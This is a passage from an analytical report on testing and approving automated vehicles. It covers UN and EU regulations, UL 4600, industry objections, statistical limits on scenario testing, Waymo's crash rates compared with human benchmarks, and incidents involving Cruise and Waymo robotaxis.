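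A few such tests can expose unrepresentative evidence but cannot measure a low failure rate. Suppose an authority runs 20 variations chosen at random. If the manufacturer has tuned the shuttle to its own scenarios and the shuttle would fail in 20% of all possible variations, the authority has a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the shuttle would fail in 1% of them, still far too many, the chance is only 18%.

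### When the rules apply

As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force, despite the June vote. The United Nations notified the treaty parties on 30 July 2026, and the regulation takes effect six months after that notification unless more than one fifth of them object. This is slower than the roughly one month that UN News expected. A country can also announce that it will not apply the regulation from the date it takes effect.

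GTR 26 has no comparable date on which it starts to bind manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of such a regulation into its own system, or to tell the UN forum why if it decides that it cannot. China told the working party in January 2026 that its national rules would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance in July 2026, with safety cases and testing methods among the possible topics, and is collecting comments until July 2027.

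### How much coverage is reasonable

Regulators have been writing a guidance document to explain terms such as "reasonable coverage". In April 2026, the European Commission proposed judging coverage by four items: the operating environment, the abilities of the ADS, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that assessors would also consider how these items depend on one another. According to a footnote, no single item can robustly document coverage.

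The connections between the items matter because separate scores can hide untested combinations. If the shuttle company has tested rain only on straight roads and left turns only in dry weather, it can tick off rain as a condition and the left turn as an ability, even though the shuttle has never turned left in the rain.

Another Commission proposal from the same day encourages the manufacturer to explain its choice of scenarios and justify their number, but removes references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Removing them is defensible for a claim that the tests cover a wide range of situations, since statistics cannot determine which situations to include. It would not be defensible for a claim about a failure rate, because a manufacturer that reports 12,000 passes as evidence of a low rate still has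 to explain how it sampled the tests and what upper limit on the rate the results support.

The guidance is still a draft. The working party reviewed it in September 2026 and sent a revised version to the UN forum for its November session, with possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). On that timetable, Regulation 185 would take effect about two months before the forum adopts the guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the draft as explaining the requirements without adding obligations, so it would not bind manufacturers. If the final version keeps the footnote, the footnote will help an assessor question a company that relies on one impressive score, but it will not in itself be a reason to refuse approval.

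### The EU regulation and UL 4600

The EU has approved fully automated vehicles under its own regulation, 2022/1426, since 2022. According to DGITM, the regulation sets a minimum set of about ten scenarios, to which the manufacturer must add others, including critical situations and failures that it can reasonably foresee. The vehicle must respond safely, but the regulation generally does not specify how. The manufacturer must then collect new scenarios from incidents and in-service monitoring. The minimum set gives every applicant the same starting point, but most of the argument for completeness depends on the manufacturer's method.

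The European Commission's amendment of March 2026 is more specific about self-parking cars. The manufacturer selects the relevant tests from a list according to the car's ODD, and the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can require additional scenarios within the ODD. Manufacturers can now sell approved self-parking cars in unlimited numbers, whereas the EU's small-series scheme limits other fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year.

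Strict criteria are easier to set for a car park than for a motorway. The amendment requires the car to avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its direction of travel, even those a careful human could not have prevented. Suppose a car starts braking after 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². From 30 km/h it needs 8.3 metres to stop, so it would hit a person who stepped out 3 metres ahead. It could stop in time only if it were driving at 16 km/h or less. A manufacturer can reasonably choose that speed in a car park, but the same approach would be impractical on a motorway.

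UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. It sets out the topics that the safety case has to address, with long lists of hazards and common mistakes to consider, but leaves the choice of tests to the company and sets no required test mileage or general pass mark. Like DGITM's families of scenarios, the lists make it harder to overlook a known problem, but working through them all does not show that the vehicle is safe. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, though the assessor, unlike an approval authority, has no legal power to keep the vehicle off the road.

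### Objections from carmakers and consumers

In early 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft of GTR 26. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting it but criticised many of its provisions. The Alliance said that requiring manufacturers to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations, with no guidance on how many scenarios were sufficient or how to quantify foreseeability, created "an infinite test space". It also objected that the rules gave no measurable definition of a competent and careful human driver, and quoted NHTSA's admission that the data and methods for such performance standards did not yet exist.

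Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, agreed with the Alliance, a carmakers' association, that the comparison with a human driver needed objective criteria, but the two disagreed about what should happen before release. Consumer Reports wanted someone independent to evaluate safety cases, because otherwise they could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides that its vehicle is safe enough. The Alliance objected to the draft's provisions on official review, saying that no country had the technical capacity to assess safety cases in such depth and that waiting for approval would delay technology that could improve safety. Where the draft required an independent reviewer, the Alliance wanted companies to be allowed to use staff from a separate part of their own organisation.

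Defenders of the rules say the lack of fixed tests is deliberate. Japan's co-chair of the group that drafted them explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass criteria (GlobalAutoRegs). AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, praised the draft for specifying what an ADS must achieve without prescribing its sensors or software, but asked for independent third-party review and public summaries of safety cases.

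The Alliance is right that the rules do not specify when a manufacturer can stop testing. But requiring a fixed number of scenarios would be a poor remedy, because a company could meet a requirement of 10,000 by running 10,000 easy ones. The number is meaningful only if the rules also specify how to draw the scenarios and what failure rate the results should rule out. The Commission's proposed guidance avoids such statistics.

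Consumer Reports and AAMVA have the stronger case on independent review. The manufacturer describes the ODD, writes the catalogue, chooses most of the tests, usually proposes the pass criteria and may also have built the simulator. A mistake in any of these can leave the coverage score at 100%, and the people who made the mistake are the least likely to notice it. The Alliance's point about capacity does not make self-assessment more reliable, but it is a reason to train more assessors and perhaps to start with small ODDs.

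### How companies test in practice

*In the Driver's Seat* is based on interviews with nine practitioners, each from a different company. The interviews lasted about an hour on average. Three of the practitioners worked in China, two in Sweden, and one each in Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. They included testers, engineers, a researcher and a managing director.

The practitioners had no fixed sequence of steps, unlike the PEGASUS engineers, who had 20. They planned tests based on the function, its requirements, the ODD, the data they had collected, the maturity of the software and the equipment available. Parking and motorway driving, for example, needed different scenarios, test environments and criteria. One system analyst in Sweden started from what had to be demonstrated and worked back to the evidence required, which is the approach closest to the reasoning of a safety case.

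Eight of the nine described testing in stages, connecting a simulated environment first to a model, then to the real software, then to the hardware and finally to a whole vehicle. They did not always follow this order, and sometimes returned to an earlier stage when the software or the scenarios changed. This makes coverage harder to report. If the shuttle passed 40 scenario types with last month's software and 20 others with this month's, the company has tested all 60, but no single version has passed them all.

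The practitioners also used simulation and physical tests for different kinds of evidence, so one could not simply replace the other. They tested on public roads, for example, partly because the complete vehicle may encounter situations there that simulations do not adequately represent. This fits the UN's requirement to assess all three pillars together. It is also another reason not to simply add their coverage together, since even many simulated runs in the rain do not make up for a missing physical test with wet brakes.

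Much of the work was practical. An engineer at a testing company described fitting vehicles with cameras, positioning equipment and devices for reading internal signals before a full-vehicle test could begin. After a failed certification test, companies needed to find and fix the fault quickly so they could retest. This pressure could encourage repairs that let the vehicle pass the test without removing the underlying fault.

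The study identifies four kinds of weakness in the evidence: inadequate scenarios, differences between simulation and deployment, problems in running and observing tests, and uncertainty about when the evidence is sufficient. These correspond closely to the premises of the safety argument. Nine interviews cannot show how common these problems are. The researchers recruited seven of the nine interviewees through existing contacts, and none of them was based in the United States, where Waymo operates its driverless taxis.

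## What miles in service add

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's public data page. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive a similar distance, 275 million miles, without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. However, Waymo's cars drove these miles after release, with many versions of the software, and at least two people have died in crashes involving them. The miles came too late to justify the decision to release the cars, but they are evidence about whether it was right.

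### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes with | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag inflating in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

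These intervals assume that Waymo's crashes are independent random events and that the human crash rate is known exactly. Waymo's method also accounts for random variation in the human crash counts, but those counts cover so many miles that this makes little difference. Neither calculation accounts for a badly chosen benchmark, which could matter far more.

The counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault. They exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records also omit untouched vehicles. For example, if a Waymo car braked needlessly and caused two cars behind it to collide, but wasn't hit itself, the crash would not be counted.

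The human crash rate is harder to measure than Waymo's. Waymo must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, while NHTSA estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury crash rate by nearly half. Without this correction, the injury crash rate of Waymo's cars would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

Crash rates also depend on whether an analyst counts crashes or the vehicles involved in them. When two human drivers collide, each has had a crash, and the average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If an analyst divides the number of crashes by the miles of all drivers, but counts every crash of a Waymo car, humans look almost twice as safe as they are.

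Waymo also matches the roads by excluding human crashes on freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. *Dynamic benchmarks* reports that this weighting raises the human crash rate by 10% to 47% in San Francisco, depending on crash severity. In Los Angeles, the effect ranges from a 7% reduction to a 34% increase. The adjustment is reasonable because busy districts have more crashes, but the company's choice of method affects the result.

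The data page doesn't account for time of day when it compares Waymo with human drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues did so by combining crash records with detailed traffic counts (*Do time of day and day of week matter*). Awan (*Waymo research*, 2026) reports that Waymo's fleet drives about four times as large a share of its miles overnight as human drivers do. Over 127 million miles, the fleet had 359 fewer injury crashes than humans would have had at the same places and times, and 53% of that reduction came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate in every period studied, but a service that ran only in the daytime would probably prevent fewer crashes per mile.

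The average human driver is also an easier standard than the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, cite an estimate that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two thirds of the average rate. If the same ratio holds for injury crashes, Waymo's cars have about 73% fewer of them than such drivers. This calculation is rough, but Waymo's advantage over the average driver is too large to be explained by drunk and distracted drivers alone.

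### How far outsiders can check the result

Waymo employees wrote much of the research behind the data page. The company replies that the methods have passed peer review, that federal rules require the crash reports, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations.

For the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars and test vehicles, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Their rate of 1.28 such crashes per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75% for the reduction.

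Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on just two Waymo crashes. The human rate for San Francisco covers the wider urban area, including quieter places than those where Waymo mostly drives, which may partly explain the smaller reduction there.

Teoh and colleagues found 1.49 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's data page uses a human benchmark of 3.77. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and the weighting towards busy districts probably explains much of the rest. Waymo's latest rate of 0.67 is 55% below even the lower benchmark. The years and places don't match, and Waymo's count includes minor injuries that human drivers might not have reported, so this comparison is pessimistic about Waymo.

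Teoh and colleagues still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. But Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as the human benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* needs no mileage because it compares only the mix of crash types. Its results are consistent with the large reduction in intersection crashes that Waymo found, though the mix cannot show that the total number of crashes is lower.

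A more serious limitation is that other companies publish little or no mileage data. A company with a good record has more reason to publish than one with a bad record, so Waymo's results are poor evidence about driverless cars in general. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every operator to report its miles by month and place.

Another objection is that an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison were empty, and 81% of the empty cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which airbags inflated also fell by 82%. This is good evidence of a safety benefit, though empty cars probably still make the injury figures look somewhat better.

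The reduction varies widely by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts, and 88 in rear-end collisions, compared with 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, but that result could be due to chance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Scenario tests can help by checking whether the car brakes later or more gently when another vehicle is close behind.

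### Why deaths are still too few

According to IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, or six over Waymo's distance. The national rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles would give only three deaths over that distance, but it is a poor benchmark for Waymo's cars because it includes freeways and counts deaths instead of vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

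At least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars. NBC Bay Area described a collision in San Francisco in early 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo car, and another car then struck the rider and drove away, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). The federal crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes the Waymo car as signaling a turn and slowing for a pedestrian. Both crashes belong in Waymo's count because the figure for human drivers also includes drivers who were not to blame.

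Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its data page lists three crashes with a serious injury or death. At most three crashes were fatal, unless there were others for which Waymo could not obtain a police report.

If six fatal crashes is the right expectation for human drivers, they would have two or fewer about 6% of the time and three or fewer about 15% of the time. With two fatal crashes, the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer than human drivers to 20% more. With three, it runs from 90% fewer to 46% more. Waymo's cars may well prevent most deaths, but these counts are not yet enough to prove it.

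The expected number of fatal crashes, six, is also uncertain. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* that the fatal crash rate was 7.5 times as high in Memphis as in Boston, and 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as during the day on weekdays. Waymo's night driving should raise the expected number, while its many miles on slow streets should lower it. Two fatal crashes would be strong evidence of an improvement if the expected number were ten, but if it were four, human drivers would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

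Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues calculated how far a fleet must drive on freeways to have an 80% chance of showing a difference with 95% confidence. Their formula gives these distances when applied to the IIHS rate for other roads:

| True reduction in fatal crashes | Other roads | Freeways |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.3 billion miles | 8.4–21.4 billion miles |
| 75% | 460 million miles | 0.7–1.9 billion miles |

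Waymo (2026) reports a total of just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026. The fleet now adds about 50 million miles every three months, and at that pace it would reach 460 million around the middle of 2027. A large reduction in deaths on city streets could therefore become detectable soon, but a small one will take many years to detect.

### New software, new cities and freeways

Waymo's data page combines the miles driven by all its software versions. The company points out that researchers routinely do this when they evaluate safety technology, and that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes for a clear result. It also says it tests each new version separately before release. Combining the miles is reasonable for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but evidence that the newest version is safe has to come from those tests.

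Miles in service can quickly reveal only a large decline in safety. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet should average between two and three injury crashes a week. If an update doubled the rate, the average would be about five. But even without a change, roughly one week in seven would have five or more by chance, so the company would need several weeks of data to be reasonably sure that the rate had risen.

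A new city raises the same difficulty. Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026 with seven injury crashes, already a clear improvement on the 56 or so predicted by the benchmark. They had no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and would have had none 15% of the time. Waymo's record in other cities makes a good result in Atlanta more believable. That record would be weaker evidence about a snowy city, because none of the cities in the data gets much snow.

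Waymo excludes freeways from its comparison with human drivers because it has driven too little on them. Freeways need their own benchmark because human drivers crash less there, and the serious crashes are of a different kind. Scanlon and colleagues found that pedestrians were involved in 1% or less of police-reported freeway crashes but in 9% to 21% of the fatal ones. An automated car could avoid most ordinary freeway crashes and still fail to recognise someone standing beside a broken-down vehicle at night.

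### Three incidents and what the tests may have missed

A crash rate can show that a fleet is performing well, but individual incidents are more useful for finding the scenarios its developers overlooked. The scenario type involved in an incident may have been missing from the catalogue, the tests may have covered too few versions of it, or the testers may have accepted a dangerous response as a pass. Companies rarely publish their catalogues, so outsiders usually have to infer which of these happened.

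In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Teoh and colleagues note that the dragging probably injured her further. In its November 2023 recall filing, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the crash for a side collision and so tried to leave the traffic lane.

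Many scenario tests would not have revealed this, because they end when the vehicles collide. A catalogue could have included a pedestrian thrown into the lane and still left out what the car does afterwards. Or Cruise may have tested pulling over after a side collision and correctly counted it as a pass, but never tested it with a person under the car. The catalogue therefore most likely lacked a combination of a known manoeuvre and an unusual situation. This is an inference, because the recall filing identifies the software error but not the contents of Cruise's catalogue.

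American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* links Waymo's December 2025 software recall to a pattern of its cars illegally passing such buses. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports more incidents after the recall.

Poor sampling is a more plausible explanation than a missing scenario type, since anyone who derived a catalogue from American traffic law would include stopped school buses. In an Atlanta case that led to a federal investigation, the car was leaving a driveway that the bus partly blocked, and Waymo said the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from there. Tests in which the car approached only from in front or behind would not have covered this.

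The pass criteria may also have been wrong. A car that slows down, detects no child and drives past the bus avoids a collision and keeps a comfortable time to collision, so it fails only if the test also checks the traffic rule. The incidents after the recall suggest that the repair did not work in every version of the scenario, but they don't show whether the tests missed those versions or wrongly passed them.

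On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

Almost any scenario catalogue includes roadworks, so the broad type was probably not missing. The tests may have included cones and signs but not a line of patrol cars. The error could also have been one of judgement, since driving around a stationary vehicle is right when it is a broken-down lorry but wrong when police are using it to close the road. The cause is still unknown, and a map error or a failure to recognise the closure would also fit these facts.

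Crash statistics capture little of this behaviour, because passing a school bus or entering a closed road adds to Waymo's injury count only if somebody gets hurt. The Verge Today also describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that the required federal reports rarely include such delays. A fleet can therefore crash far less often than human drivers and still make mistakes that few of them would make.

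A crash doesn't always reveal a gap in the scenario catalogue. Federal investigators are examining a collision in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. A child entering the road is one of the most familiar scenario types. Investigators have to establish whether a careful driver could have avoided the collision before anyone can conclude that the tests were inadequate.

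### Turning an incident into a test

The UN rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report on their safety. This gives them a way to improve their scenario catalogues after release. To make an incident useful, engineers need to:

1. save the recording and rebuild the situation in a simulator;
2. run the software version that was driving, to check that it makes the same mistake;
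3. add a scenario type, widen the parameter ranges or change the pass criterion, depending on what was wrong;
4. repair the software and test it in many variations of the incident;
5. repeat the rest of the catalogue, in case the repair has caused a new fault;
6. check in traffic whether the behaviour returns.

Testers can easily neglect to run the old software through the new test. If the old software passes, the simulation has left out whatever caused the incident, and a pass by the repaired software is little evidence that the repair works.

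The process depends on which events companies have to report. In the United States, operators must report certain crashes if the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA raised the threshold for property damage in June 2025. Teoh and colleagues expect this to make crash rates easier to compare, because 78% of the older reports in their sample described crashes too minor for a person to have called the police. But a scraped bumper can be an early sign of a scenario that would injure someone at a higher speed, so operators have good reason to keep studying minor contacts even when they no longer have to report them.

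Other companies could learn from the reports too, but nearly all the descriptions Teoh and colleagues read were partly redacted, and some were completely redacted. A competitor may learn that a car hit a cyclist but not the speeds, positions or visibility it would need to build a test.

Monitoring works best when a dangerous mistake is much more common than the harm it causes. Suppose a child is crossing one of every 100 times a car illegally passes a school bus. An operator that detects every illegal pass will probably have many chances to correct the software before a child is in danger. This requires looking for the violations themselves, since an operator that waits for crashes will miss those chances.

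Rare faults appear and recur sooner in a large fleet. If a fault causes an injury once in 50 million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will have the first injury after about three months on average. Kalra and Paddock's 100 test cars would take more than two years. If the fault causes an injury once in a million miles, the large fleet will have about four injuries a week until the company repairs the software or stops the cars.

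Some faults give no warning before they cause harm. Pulling over after a side collision is usually sensible, and thousands of harmless examples would not have revealed the danger of doing so with a person under the car. Monitoring could add that scenario to the catalogue only after somebody had been hurt. Finding it earlier required someone to think of it, or a search in simulation that continued past the impact.
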